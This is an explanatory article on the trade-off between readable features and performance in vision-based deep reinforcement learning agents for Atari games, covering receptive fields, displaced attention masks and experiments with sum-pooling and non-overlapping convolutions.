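# Readable features versus performance in vision-based deep reinforcement learning agents

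## What is a visual agent, and what would it mean to read its features?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. The environment then returns a new situation and a number, the reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. In vision-based deep reinforcement learning, the description is an image, and a neural network with many layers turns it into an action. The first layers, called the encoder or feature extractor, convert the pixels into a few thousand numbers, the features. The later layers choose an action from those numbers alone.

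People usually cannot read these features. The encoder learns them during training, and a printout of 3,000 numbers does not show which respond to the ball and which to the score counter. Researchers have built encoders with readable features, but some learned more slowly or scored lower than ordinary ones. Whether an encoder can avoid these drawbacks depends a good deal on how it works.

### Frames, actions and reward

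Most of the evidence comes from games for the Atari 2600 console, which researchers run in an emulator. The raw screen measures 210 by 160 pixels and refreshes 60 times a second. The reward is the change in game score. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, describes the standard set-up, in which the agent receives only the sign of that change: +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A Breakout brick worth seven points therefore counts the same as a brick worth one.

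A policy is the agent's rule for acting. It maps each state to an action or to a probability for every possible action. The total reward that the agent collects is the return, and a value is an estimate of the return to come. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the value of a state from the value of taking a particular action in that state. The second quantity has the symbol Q, and van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write it as

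$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a\right]$$

where π is the policy, s the state, a the action and R the successive rewards. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At their setting of 0.99, a reward delayed by a hundred steps keeps about 37% of its weight.

The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which researchers at DeepMind described in 2015, outputs one such value per action, and the agent normally takes the action with the largest value. DQN stores its experience and replays it in small batches. For each replayed step, it adjusts the network's weights to bring its old estimate closer to a better-informed one, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other algorithm that *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025)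 introduces at length, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and keeps each change small. Both algorithms update the whole network, including the encoder. The encoder therefore learns features that help to predict or collect reward, and neither objective includes a term for whether a person could understand them.

### The standard Atari encoder

The encoder of the 2015 DQN has become the default. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the example to copy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 2D Physics-Based Object Manipulation in Clutter* (2023) uses the same three layers for a task unrelated to Atari.

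The agent's input is a stack of four greyscale frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the stack makes the game more fully observable, as *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. In the common software version, the program makes each of these frames from four raw ones by keeping two and taking the brighter value at each pixel. One input thus draws on eight raw frames from a stretch of sixteen, about a quarter of a second of play.

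Three convolutional layers then process the stack. In a convolution a small block of weights, the kernel, slides across the image. At each stop the layer multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results, which gives one number. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the distance the window moves between stops. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the number of stops along one side, for an input of width i, kernel size k, stride s and no padding at the edges:

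$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

The first Atari layer has kernels 8 pixels wide and a stride of 4, so each kernel stops at (84 − 8)/4 + 1 = 20 positions in each direction. The layer has 32 kernels, so its output is a 20×20 grid with 32 numbers at every position. A grid of feature vectors like this is called a feature map. The second layer slides its own kernels over this map, and the third layer does the same with the second layer's output. The network sets all negative numbers to zero between layers.

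| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Feature map | Numbers per position | Receptive field (pixels) | Spacing of positions (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 20×20 | 32 | 8×8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 9×9 | 64 | 20×20 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 7×7 | 64 | 36×36 | 8 |

The network flattens the last map into a list of 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. A fully connected layer, which has a separate weight between each input and each output, reduces the list to 512 numbers, and a final layer turns those into action values. About 95% of the network's roughly 1.7 million weights are in the 512-unit layer. Because this layer has separate weights for each of the 49 positions, it can treat a ball on the left differently from a ball on the right.

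The receptive field is the region of the input that can influence one position in a feature map. It grows from layer to layer, since each window looks at the outputs of earlier windows. By the formula in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), its width after three layers is

$$1 + (8-1) + (4-1)\cdot 4 + (3-1)\cdot 4\cdot 2 = 36$$

pixels. Neighbouring positions in the 7×7 map lie only 8 pixels apart, so their receptive fields share 28 of their 36 columns. One position covers 43% of the width of the screen, and a pixel near the middle of the screen falls within the receptive fields of between 16 and 25 of the 49 positions. A strong activation in one cell therefore gives only a rough idea of where its cause lies.

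A designer can remove the overlap by making the stride equal to the kernel size. For example, a single convolution with kernel size 4 and stride 4 would divide the 84×84-pixel frame into a 21×21 grid of tiles, with each pixel in exactly one tile. This arrangement has spatial preservation, meaning that every feature position corresponds to one known region of the image.

### What people mean by readable

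A "readable" agent is often one that shows where it is looking. With an attention mask, the agent computes a weight for each position in its feature map and multiplies the feature vector there by that weight. A viewer can overlay the weights on the screen as bright and dark patches. A saliency map looks similar and shows how strongly each part of the image affects the agent's output. Both show only locations. If a bright patch covers the ball and two bricks, a viewer can't tell from the picture which of them mattered.

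Other researchers want the features themselves to stand for things with names, such as the ball's coordinates or the number of lives left. Atari games do have a compact description. The console's working memory, which *An Atari Model Zoo* treats as the true state of the game, holds 1,024 bits, while the encoder takes in 28,224 grey values. Saulières points to relational reinforcement learning, where the agent reasons over objects and their relations, and those relations can then be used to explain its behaviour. But someone, or some other program, has to decide what counts as an object.

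Features can also be readable in a weaker sense, where they look like any others but analysis can work out what they respond to. In an early attempt, DQN's designers applied t-SNE to the network's hidden layers. This technique arranges long lists of numbers as points on a page so that similar lists land close together. Cheng and colleagues note that t-SNE clusters may mean little to people without a background in machine learning. A newer tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. The example Cheng and colleagues cite is from a language model, not an agent that plays from images.

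An agent can be readable in one of these senses without being readable in the others. It can produce a sharp mask even if nobody can name the underlying features, and a list of the objects it detects does not by itself show which object determined its last move.

*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) separates post-hoc explanation methods, which are applied to an agent already trained, from built-in ones, which add a component to the agent's architecture. A typical post-hoc method blurs one patch of the frame at a time and records how much the agent's outputs change. This does not change the agent itself, so it cannot lower the score, but the resulting picture may lack faithfulness, meaning that it fails to show what the agent actually uses. An attention mask is a built-in component that takes part in every decision, so it can change how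 well the agent plays.

Building an attention mask into an agent does not make the agent transparent, because the layers that process the scaled features remain as opaque as before. Saulières uses the word "intrinsic" only for policies that people can interpret by design, such as a set of rules. Cheng and colleagues likewise group attention masks with other methods that pick out important inputs, and they put decision trees in a separate class of self-explaining models.

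### How researchers measure the cost

Raw scores are useless for comparing games, because a good score in Pong is 21 and a good score in Crazy Climber is above 100,000. Researchers therefore rescale them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a human reference player at 100%:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

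For Breakout, van Hasselt and colleagues list 1.7 points for random play, 31.8 for the human player and 401.2 for DQN. DQN's normalised score is therefore (401.2 − 1.7)/(31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327%. The formula remains in use, for example in *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which proposes a newer Atari encoder. However, the human player is only a reference point, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses human record scores instead, a much harder standard.

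Averaging over many games can also mislead, because a few games can dominate the mean. Across 49 games, DQN's mean score is 241.1% and its median is 93.5%, so it is far above human level by the mean but slightly below it by the median. The gap comes from games where the human barely beat random play. In Boxing, the human scored only 4.2 points more than random play, so any decent agent gets an enormous percentage. Video Pinball (2,539%), Boxing (1,708%) and Breakout together account for 114 of the 241 percentage points in the mean. The same problem appeared in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark. One method there looked much better than its rivals on average because of a single game, Zaxxon.

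The median resists such outliers, but it can also miss large differences on individual games. *The Reactor* (2017) observes that an agent that scores nothing in Montezuma's Revenge and one that scores 2,500 points get the same median, since both are below the human score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median, and recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs. A readable encoder could therefore ruin an agent's scores on a dozen hard games with little effect on the median, while in the mean, one large gain in Video Pinball could outweigh many small losses.

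Chance also affects scores, so two training runs of the same agent can end with quite different results. Published comparisons commonly use three to ten runs, but Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians reliably on a benchmark of 26 games takes more like 50 to 100. A difference of a few percentage points between two encoders, each trained a handful of times, is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

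Finally, "performance" can mean either the final score an agent reaches after long training, traditionally 200 million frames, or its learning efficiency, which is how well it plays after a given number of frames. Atari 100k, the benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues studied, tests learning efficiency by allowing 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Traditional training is 500 times as long. An encoder can do badly on one measure and well on the other, and comparing agents at a single point in training doesn't show whether an agent is learning slowly or has reached its limit.

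### The dilemma

Nikulin and colleagues illustrated the conflict with two agents they had built. One matched the ordinary encoder's play but produced coarse maps, and the other had small receptive fields and produced sharp maps but scored lower. They ended by asking, "can we have the best of both worlds?" They thought built-in interpretability often significantly reduced reward, and that designers usually had to choose between interpretability and the best performance.

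*Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) attributes the conflict between readable features and performance to the convolution. Overlapping windows extract features efficiently, but they make it harder to tell exactly where on the screen a feature is. Non-overlapping windows preserve that location but, the paper argues, make the agent learn less efficiently. It proposes a two-stage encoder, with a readable stage followed by an unconstrained one.

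The two versions are close but not equivalent. Nikulin and colleagues report a lower score after a fixed amount of training, whereas Pham and Cangelosi describe a loss of learning efficiency, which more training might in principle make up for. Both findings concern masks, and so where an agent looks. Neither finding is much reason to expect the same loss from features that represent objects, or from units that researchers can decode after training.

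## Why do attention maps land beside the object the agent is looking at?

On the last convolutional layer of the standard Atari encoder, an attention mask is a 7 by 7 grid of weights, while the frame is 84 by 84 pixels. According to Pham and Cangelosi, researchers commonly enlarge the mask to fill the frame, so that each weight covers a 12 by 12 pixel square. But the encoder computed the feature for each weight from a 36 by 36 pixel window, whose centre is often outside that square.

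### The displacement formula

Pham and Cangelosi give a formula for the resulting error, which takes only a few steps to derive. Consider one axis of an image that is W pixels wide, and a convolution with kernel size L and stride S. If there is no padding and the windows fit the image exactly, the kernel stops at N = (W − L)/S + 1 positions. Stretching N weights over W pixels gives each weight a cell of width

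$$c = \frac{W}{N} = \frac{S}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}$$

Count the positions from m = 0. Window m starts at pixel mS, but its cell starts at mc. Now take a point l pixels into the window. Its true location is mS + l. The stretched picture fits the whole window into the cell, so the same point appears at mc + lc/L. The displacement is the difference between the two:

$$D = mS\left(1 - \frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right) + l\left(1 - \frac{S}{L}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \frac{S-L}{W}}\right)$$

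A negative D means that the mask appears too far to the right. The vertical axis works in the same way.

If the stride equals the kernel size, then c = S = L and both terms are zero for every m and l. This is why a non-overlapping convolution has spatial preservation, provided the windows fill the image exactly. With kernel size 8 and stride 8, an 84-pixel axis fits only ten windows, and the convolution ignores the last four pixels. Stretching the ten weights over all 84 pixels then moves the start of the last cell from pixel 72 to pixel 75.6.

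The first layer of the standard encoder, with kernel size 8 and stride 4, has 20 positions, and each cell is 4.2 pixels wide. The last window starts at pixel 76 and its cell at 79.8. Both end at the edge of the image, so their centres are 1.9 pixels apart, which a viewer would hardly notice.

The error is much larger for the whole encoder. Its three layers together have the geometry of a single convolution with kernel size 36 and stride 8, which gives 7 positions and cells 12 pixels wide.

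| Position | Window (pixels) | Window centre | Stretched cell (pixels) | Cell centre | Error in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–36 | 18 | 0–12 | 6 | 12 to the left |
| 1 | 8–44 | 26 | 12–24 | 18 | 8 to the left |
| 2 | 16–52 | 34 | 24–36 | 30 | 4 to the left |
| 3 | 24–60 | 42 | 36–48 | 42 | none |
| 4 | 32–68 | 50 | 48–60 | 54 | 4 to the right |
| 5 | 40–76 | 58 | 60–72 | 66 | 8 to the right |
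| 6 | 48–84 | 66 | 72–84 | 78 | 12 to the right |

The window centres are 8 pixels apart, but the cell centres in the stretched mask are 12 pixels apart, so stretching magnifies the mask one and a half times about the middle of the screen. The patch always moves outward by an amount that depends only on its position in the grid, reaching a seventh of the screen's width at the edges.

### Padding can remove the shift

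The formula applies to an encoder with no padding, meaning no border of zeros around the image. Dumoulin and Visin treat an image with p zeros on each side as an image of width W + 2p. The number of positions becomes (W + 2p − L)/S + 1, and window m starts at mS − p. If 2p = L − S, there are W/S positions, each cell is exactly S pixels wide, and the centre of every window coincides with the centre of its cell. In the first Atari layer, two zeros on each side would give 21 positions with cells 4 pixels wide, which would remove the shift even though the windows still overlap.

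*Show, Attend and Tell* (2015), an early paper on attention in image captioning, used a network whose feature maps shrink only at the pooling layers. This implies padded convolutions, so enlarging the 14×14 attention masks by a factor of 16 put the patches in the right places. The paper noted that the receptive fields of neighbouring positions were "highly overlapping", which padding does not change.

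### One object can light up several positions

Pham and Cangelosi call this overlap the one-to-many problem. An object in a region where windows overlap contributes to the features at several positions, and the mask may give weight to any of them. In the standard encoder, a pixel at least 24 pixels from the edge lies in 4 or 5 windows along each axis. Nearer the edge, the number falls to 3, then 2, then 1. Yuan, Alsallakh and colleagues demonstrate this decline in *Convolution Can Incur Foveation Effects* and note that the choice of padding can eliminate it or make it worse.

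A ball at pixel 42, in the middle of the axis, lies in the windows of positions 1 to 5, whose stretched cells run from pixel 12 to pixel 72. The formula gives no error at the centre of the middle window, but the mask could still show this ball as a patch centred 24 pixels to either side, or as several patches at once. As long as the information about the ball gets through, training does not favour the position closest to it.

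Some positions are still more likely than others, because pixels near the centre of a window have more influence on the output. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in many deep networks pixel influence roughly follows a bell curve that covers only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field. This happens because a central pixel can reach the output by many paths through the layers, while an outer pixel can reach it by very few.

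Along one axis of the Atari encoder, each of the 12 central pixels in a 36-pixel window has four paths to the output, while each of the four pixels at either end has one. Half of all the paths start in the middle third of the window. At the edge of the screen, the stretched cell covers the outer third of its window, where only a quarter of the paths start. Stretching therefore places the attention over a part of the window that probably matters less than the middle.

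Still, the bell curve does not make the map accurate. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, the curve narrows relative to the window with the square root of the number of layers, so three layers narrow it only a little. They also found that the effective field can grow during training. A path count also assumes equal weights, but a trained kernel may respond strongly to something near the edge of its window.

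### Moving objects leave a trail

Motion, as well as overlapping windows, can make a patch miss its object. A moving object is in a different place in each of the four stacked frames. The first convolution combines all four frames at each location, so the mask has a single weight there, whichever frame the information came from. If the agent uses the ball's earlier positions as well as its latest one, the mask highlights the ball's path. Pham and Cangelosi call this "trajectory attention", and it appears in their non-overlapping masks.

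The newest and oldest frames in the stack are about 12 screen refreshes apart. In that time, a ball that moves sideways one screen pixel per refresh covers about 12 of the screen's 160 pixels, or about 6 of the 84 in the agent's input. A viewer who lays the mask over only the newest frame will see part of the bright streak on empty background behind the ball. In this case the mask is correct, and the mismatch comes from showing only one of the four frames.

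### Do the reported shifts fit the explanation?

Pham and Cangelosi looked for displacement in two sets of attention maps. They produced the first set by replacing the non-overlapping convolutions in their own encoder with overlapping ones. In Pong and Enduro, the resulting maps were blurred, with several patches for one object and what they call random shifts. The second set came from the agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019), which computes four maps at each step, one for each attention head. In Space Invaders, Pham and Cangelosi saw the patches for the enemies shifted to the top left in one head and to the bottom left in another. In River Raid, one head's patch lay to the left of a fuel tank, and another head had several patches scattered around the tank.

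These observations come from looking at example frames. Pham and Cangelosi did not measure any distances, and they acknowledge that interpretability has no standard benchmark. They also had to judge by eye which object each patch belonged to.

The displacement formula does not explain the observed shifts. All four heads share one feature map, so the formula predicts the same shift in every head at a given position and cannot account for enemies shifted up in one head and down in another. Mott and colleagues' encoder also evidently uses padding, because it turns the full 210 by 160 pixel screen into a 27×20 map, whereas its two convolutional layers would produce a 24×18 map without padding. Horizontally, each cell is 160/20 = 8 pixels wide, which equals the combined stride of the two layers. If the padding is split evenly between the two sides, there should be no systematic sideways shift,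 yet all three of the displaced patches described above lay to the left. Vertically, the cells are 7.8 pixels tall against a stride of 8, which accounts for a few pixels at most.

The one-to-many problem fits these observations better, because different heads can select different neighbours of the same object. It also fits the random shifts in Pham and Cangelosi's comparison, where the formula would predict a steady outward drift. But Mott and colleagues' agent differs in other ways that could move a patch. It receives one frame at a time and has a convolutional memory, which can pass information between neighbouring positions from one step to the next, so a feature may reflect something that was in a neighbouring position a moment earlier.

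The agent may also be attending to an empty spot on purpose. Mott and colleagues describe "trip wires", places the agent watches for objects to cross. In Space Invaders, one follows the player's ship on each side, and the agent dodges when a bullet reaches either one. A trip wire looks like a misplaced mask to someone who expects every bright patch to sit on an object.

There is some evidence against a large displacement in this agent. Mott and colleagues also ran the post-hoc blurring test on it. This test acts on the pixels directly, so it doesn't stretch the mask. In their Ms. Pac-Man example, the sensitive areas matched the attention masks well. One example doesn't settle the matter for Space Invaders or River Raid, because nobody reports making the same comparison on the disputed frames.

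*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) measures displacement in networks that classify a picture by comparing regions of it with learned examples. The researchers drew a box around the region that a network's explanation highlighted, then altered only the pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would weaken the match most. If the match depended only on the highlighted region, these changes would not affect it, but in one of their illustrations its strength fell by 75%. The benchmark also records how far the box moves. A similar test on an Atari mask could distinguish a patch that is in the wrong place from one that only looks odd to a viewer.

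### Drawing each window where it really is

The systematic shift comes from how the map is drawn, so it can be removed without changing the agent. In 2019, Nikulin and colleagues did this with a transposed convolution, which spreads one number over a whole window, whereas an ordinary convolution combines a window into one number. They used a kernel filled with ones, so each attention weight brightens its entire receptive field evenly, and brightness adds up where the fields overlap. For the last position in the table above, the patch now runs from pixel 48 to pixel 84, with its centre correctly at 66. Of the nine earlier agents they list, at least two and probably four had relied on enlarging a coarse map.

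The way the map is drawn can also make the middle look too bright. Pixels in the middle of the screen lie in up to 25 windows, while a corner pixel lies in only one. If the program just adds the patches together, an even mask makes some pixels near the middle 25 times brighter than those in the corners. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of windows that contain it would correct this.

Similar corrections have appeared in image classification. Pham and Cangelosi believe they were the first to address and solve the spatial problem in vision-based attention models, but Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues had already objected in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) that enlarging a map ignores the architecture that produced it. Working with the same family of classifiers as Sacha and colleagues, they replaced the enlarged maps with ones based on exact receptive fields. In most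 of the earlier networks they examined, the average receptive field was the entire image, so there was no basis for highlighting a small part of it.

Drawing the true receptive field is better than stretching the cell, but it makes the map look less precise, because a receptive field covers 18% of the Atari frame and a stretched cell covers 2%. The coarse maps from Nikulin and colleagues' better-scoring agent already had this correction.

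No way of drawing the mask can show where inside the 36-pixel window the information lay. The 64 numbers at a position may well encode whether the ball is on the left or the right of the window, and the later layers can use that. But the mask multiplies all 64 by the same weight, so the picture can't show the distinction. Carmichael and colleagues consider any attribution to particular pixels within a receptive field unverifiable. Nikulin and colleagues considered computing how sensitive the attention weights are to each pixel, which would distinguish pixels within the window, and thought it mathematically sounder than enlarging the mask. They rejected it because the pictures were extremely noisy. A designer who wants the mask itself to be more precise has to make the windows smaller.

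## Why can a sharper map lower the score?

Smaller windows make the map sharper, but Nikulin and colleagues' small-window agent scored lower than the ordinary one in five of six games. The two agents' encoders differed in several ways, and their additional experiments suggest that the small windows were not the main cause of the lower scores.

### The Free-Lunch Saliency experiment

The attention module sits between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. It has two convolutional layers of its own, which reduce the features around each position to a single number x. The module turns x into an attention weight with the SoftPlus function,

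$$a = \ln(1 + e^{x})$$

and multiplies every feature at that position by a. The weights are always positive, and they don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the module can brighten one place without dimming another. If x is zero everywhere, every position gets the weight ln 2, or about 0.69, and the mask only rescales the features evenly.

Nikulin and colleagues combined this module with two encoders, Sparse and Dense. Sparse consists of the three standard Atari convolutional layers. Dense is a different stack of convolutions whose final windows and strides are small.

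A fine grid would take too much memory. With 64 features per position, the fully connected layer would grow from 1.6 million weights for the standard 7×7 grid to 52 million for a 40×40 grid. Dense therefore uses sum-pooling, which adds up the masked feature vectors from all positions and passes on only the total, whose length doesn't depend on the grid size.

The researchers trained every agent with PPO for 50 million steps, which is the traditional 200 million frames at four frames per step. For each game and architecture, they trained five agents with different random seeds, then evaluated each agent 8,192 times with a seed not used in training. The table shows the mean scores.

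| Game | Plain encoder | Sparse | Sparse with sum-pooling | Dense with sum-pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 3,356 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 520 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 1,917 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,317 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,150 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,847 | 1,549 |

Sparse did at least as well as the plain encoder in every game except BeamRider, where it scored 5% less. Its large lead in Space Invaders is unreliable, since the standard deviation there (13,230) is larger than the mean. Dense scored 88% less than the plain encoder in BeamRider, 60% less in Space Invaders and 44% less in Enduro, but slightly more in Ms. Pac-Man.

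The Breakout scores probably understate the gap, because a player can clear the wall only twice, which caps the score at 864. When the researchers made the bricks keep coming back, the plain encoder's mean score rose to 652, while Dense's went only from 532 to 534.

### Most of the loss came with sum-pooling

Dense has 280,358 weights, about a sixth as many as the plain encoder, so comparing the two mixes the effects of smaller windows, sum-pooling and a much smaller network. To separate them, Nikulin and colleagues added sum-pooling to Sparse. The windows stayed 36 pixels wide, but the network shrank to 263,846 weights. Scores fell in all six games, with drops ranging from 17% in Breakout to 80% in Space Invaders.

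This intermediate agent is a fairer comparison for Dense than the plain encoder, because it and Dense both use sum-pooling and are almost the same size. Dense scored 2% to 19% higher than the intermediate agent in four games, 16% lower in Space Invaders and 74% lower in BeamRider. With five agents per game, the smaller differences are weak evidence, but the results show no sign of a general penalty for sharper maps.

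Even in BeamRider, the small windows may not be to blame. The researchers also trained RS-PPO, an earlier attention design. It works on the standard encoder's coarse map, does no sum-pooling and has 2% more weights than the plain encoder. It scored 583 in BeamRider, less than Dense, so something other than small windows can evidently keep an agent below 1,000 points in this game.

Nikulin and colleagues suggest that sum-pooling hurts performance because it discards position. In Breakout, for example, if the ball and the paddle swap sides, the sum of the features can stay the same even though the right move is now the opposite one. Mott and colleagues had dealt with this by attaching fixed position signals to the features before summing them, but Nikulin and colleagues did not test this remedy.

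Later work makes the explanation less certain. In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) averaged the features over all positions. This discards position as thoroughly as summing does, since an average is the sum divided by a constant. Averaging still raised the scores of Rainbow, a successor to DQN, across 60 Atari games, and it also helped with the small encoder from 2015. However, their experiments by default use a fully connected layer four times the usual width, and widening this layer harms the ordinary design. Some of the gain may therefore come from offsetting this harm, which does not arise in a network of normal size.

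Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025), in *Impoola*, got a similar result with PPO, the algorithm from the 2019 experiment. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. With averaging, their encoder had 409,488 weights instead of 1,441,680, yet it scored higher on unfamiliar levels. So having fewer weights doesn't by itself explain a low score.

Averaging helped most in games where the view does not follow the player's character. The ordinary encoder did better in only two games, both with a view centred on the character, and mainly early in training. Trumpp and colleagues also tested a compromise that averages within each quarter of the map, which keeps a rough record of position. It matched the ordinary encoder in games with a centred view and beat it in the others, though by less than full averaging did.

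The size of the windows may explain part of the disagreement. By the receptive-field formula, each position in the last map of Trumpp and colleagues' 15-layer encoder has a window over 130 pixels wide, while the image is 64 pixels wide. A single feature vector can therefore record the relative positions of two distant objects, and averaging can preserve this information. A window covers only 43% of the screen's width in Sparse and less in Dense, so pooling can lose the relation between objects that are further apart. But window size does not explain why averaging also helped the small encoder in Sokar and Castro's experiments.

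Another possibility is that adding 49 vectors, instead of averaging them, produces numbers large enough to disturb learning. The 2019 results offer some evidence against this. One of the other agents, DAQN, pooled its features with a weighted average and still scored below the plain encoder in all six games.

### Normalising the mask, and moving it

A designer can also make the map more selective by normalising the attention weights, so that raising one lowers the others. Nikulin and colleagues tested a version of Sparse that divides the mask by its sum, which makes the weights always add up to one. Its mean score was 37% lower in Ms. Pac-Man, 52% lower in Seaquest, almost unchanged in BeamRider and higher in Space Invaders, though the spread there was very large.

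The losses have two plausible causes. Normalising the mask fixes the total weight, so a ghost that comes into view can gain weight only if something else loses it, which is a drawback in a game with several threats at once. Normalising also shrinks the features. An even mask over 49 positions gives each a weight of about 0.02, whereas the unnormalised module starts from about 0.69, so the next layer receives signals 34 times weaker. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Pham and Cangelosi normalise their mask with a softmax function to make the agent select only the important features.

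Moving the module changes the map's sharpness without any pooling. Nikulin and colleagues placed it after the first convolutional layer, where the windows are only 8 pixels wide. The agent scored 7,468 in BeamRider, 4,942 in Enduro and 4,720 in Ms. Pac-Man, and overall it did about as well as Sparse. Small windows therefore need not lower the score, at least when ordinary convolutions follow the mask.

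The pictures, however, tended to be less coherent than those from Sparse, probably because the first layer detects only small patterns such as edges, and the module has to weigh them before later layers can combine them into anything like an object. Placing a module after every layer did not lower the scores overall either, but the sum of the masks was very blurry.

### What overlapping windows give a learner

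None of these experiments tested non-overlapping windows, which Pham and Cangelosi blame for inefficient learning. There are good reasons to expect some cost. With kernel size L and stride S, an object lies whole inside at least one window, wherever it is along an axis, only if its width w satisfies

$$w \le L - S + 1$$

Ignoring the edges of the image, this holds for objects up to 5 pixels wide in the first layer of the standard Atari encoder. If the stride equals the kernel size, it holds only for objects one pixel wide.

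An object 4 pixels wide and 4 pixels high can sit in 64 positions relative to a grid of 8-pixel tiles, and in 39 of them a tile border cuts it into two or four pieces. The same object produces different features depending on where the border falls, and later layers have to learn that these features all represent the same object. *Transforming medical imaging with Transformers?* (2022) notes that non-overlapping patches partly break up the internal structure of an image, although they also avoid redundant computation.

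Overlap also makes features change more gradually as objects move. With kernel size 8 and stride 4, a dot that leaves one window has already been inside the next one for four pixels. With tiles, the dot disappears from one feature vector and appears in its neighbour in a single step. It also moves from one edge of the kernel to the opposite edge, where the weights may be quite different. The correct action usually changes little when a ball moves by one pixel, so the later layers have more to learn when the features jump. *PVT v2* (2021), a paper on an image classifier, uses overlapping patches for a similar reason, to capture what it calls local continuity.

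Training can probably reduce the problem. For example, *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pads each image by 4 pixels on every side, then randomly crops it back to 84×84 pixels. The network sees the same scene at many small offsets, so an object that a border cuts in one training image may be whole in another.

### Does a non-overlapping convolution lose parameter sharing?

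Pham and Cangelosi explain the lower score differently. They argue that a convolution whose stride equals its kernel size "loses the parameter sharing" between operations. Parameter sharing normally means that a layer uses the same weights at many positions, and in this sense the claim is wrong, because a non-overlapping convolution applies one set of kernels to every tile.

The first Atari layer still shares its weights across tiles when the stride changes from 4 to 8. Its 32 kernels have 8,192 weights in total at either stride, whereas separate weights for each of the 100 tiles would require 819,200. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) likewise describes dividing an image into patches as a special case of convolution.

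Increasing the stride from 4 to 8 reduces the number of positions where the layer applies its kernels from 400 to 100 per image, so each weight receives its learning signal from fewer examples. Each pixel is also multiplied by only one weight per kernel instead of four. Pham and Cangelosi may have had something like this in mind, since they say that sharing gives the network flexibility in how it transforms the image. But both changes follow from the larger stride and the loss of overlap.

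They also blame missing parameter sharing for the weaker results of their non-overlapping encoder when it is used alone, but its tiles already share parameters, and the standalone version lacks the later convolutional layers. Adding parameter sharing would therefore change nothing, whereas an overlapping layer after the tiles can combine the pieces of a divided object.

### Tests with image classifiers

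The best evidence on patches comes from vision transformers. These networks divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a feature vector called a token, and let every token exchange information with all the others. The first layer is usually a convolution with kernel size and stride both 16, so the patches don't overlap.

Xiao and colleagues replaced this layer with a short stack of overlapping 3×3 convolutions, most with stride 2, that produces the same number of tokens. To keep computation equal, they removed one of the transformer's later blocks. They measured the error on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the percentage of images for which the network's top prediction was wrong.

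For one medium-sized model, the error after 100 passes through the data was 23.3% with patches and 20.9% with overlapping convolutions. After 400 passes, it was 19.6% and 18.6%. The gap shrank from 2.4 to 1.0 percentage points, so much of the extra error with patches came from slower learning, but some remained. Patches also made training more sensitive to the choice of optimiser. When Xiao and colleagues used a simpler optimiser in 50-pass training runs, the error rose by 5.3 points with patches and 0.7 points with overlapping convolutions.

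This comparison changes the number of layers as well as the overlap, because a stack of several layers replaces a single one. Xiao and colleagues also tested four mixed designs, each with three overlapping layers followed by one non-overlapping layer. The table shows the results after 50 passes and the width of each token's window, calculated with the receptive-field formula. In every design, neighbouring windows are 16 pixels apart.

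| First layers | Kernel size of the non-overlapping layer | Window (pixels) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches only | 16 | 16 | 27.7% |
| Overlapping layers only | none | 31 | 24.0% |
| Mixed | 2 | 23 | 24.3% |
| Mixed | 4 | 27 | 24.3% |
| Mixed | 8 | 25 | 25.1% |
| Mixed | 16 | 22 | 26.2% |

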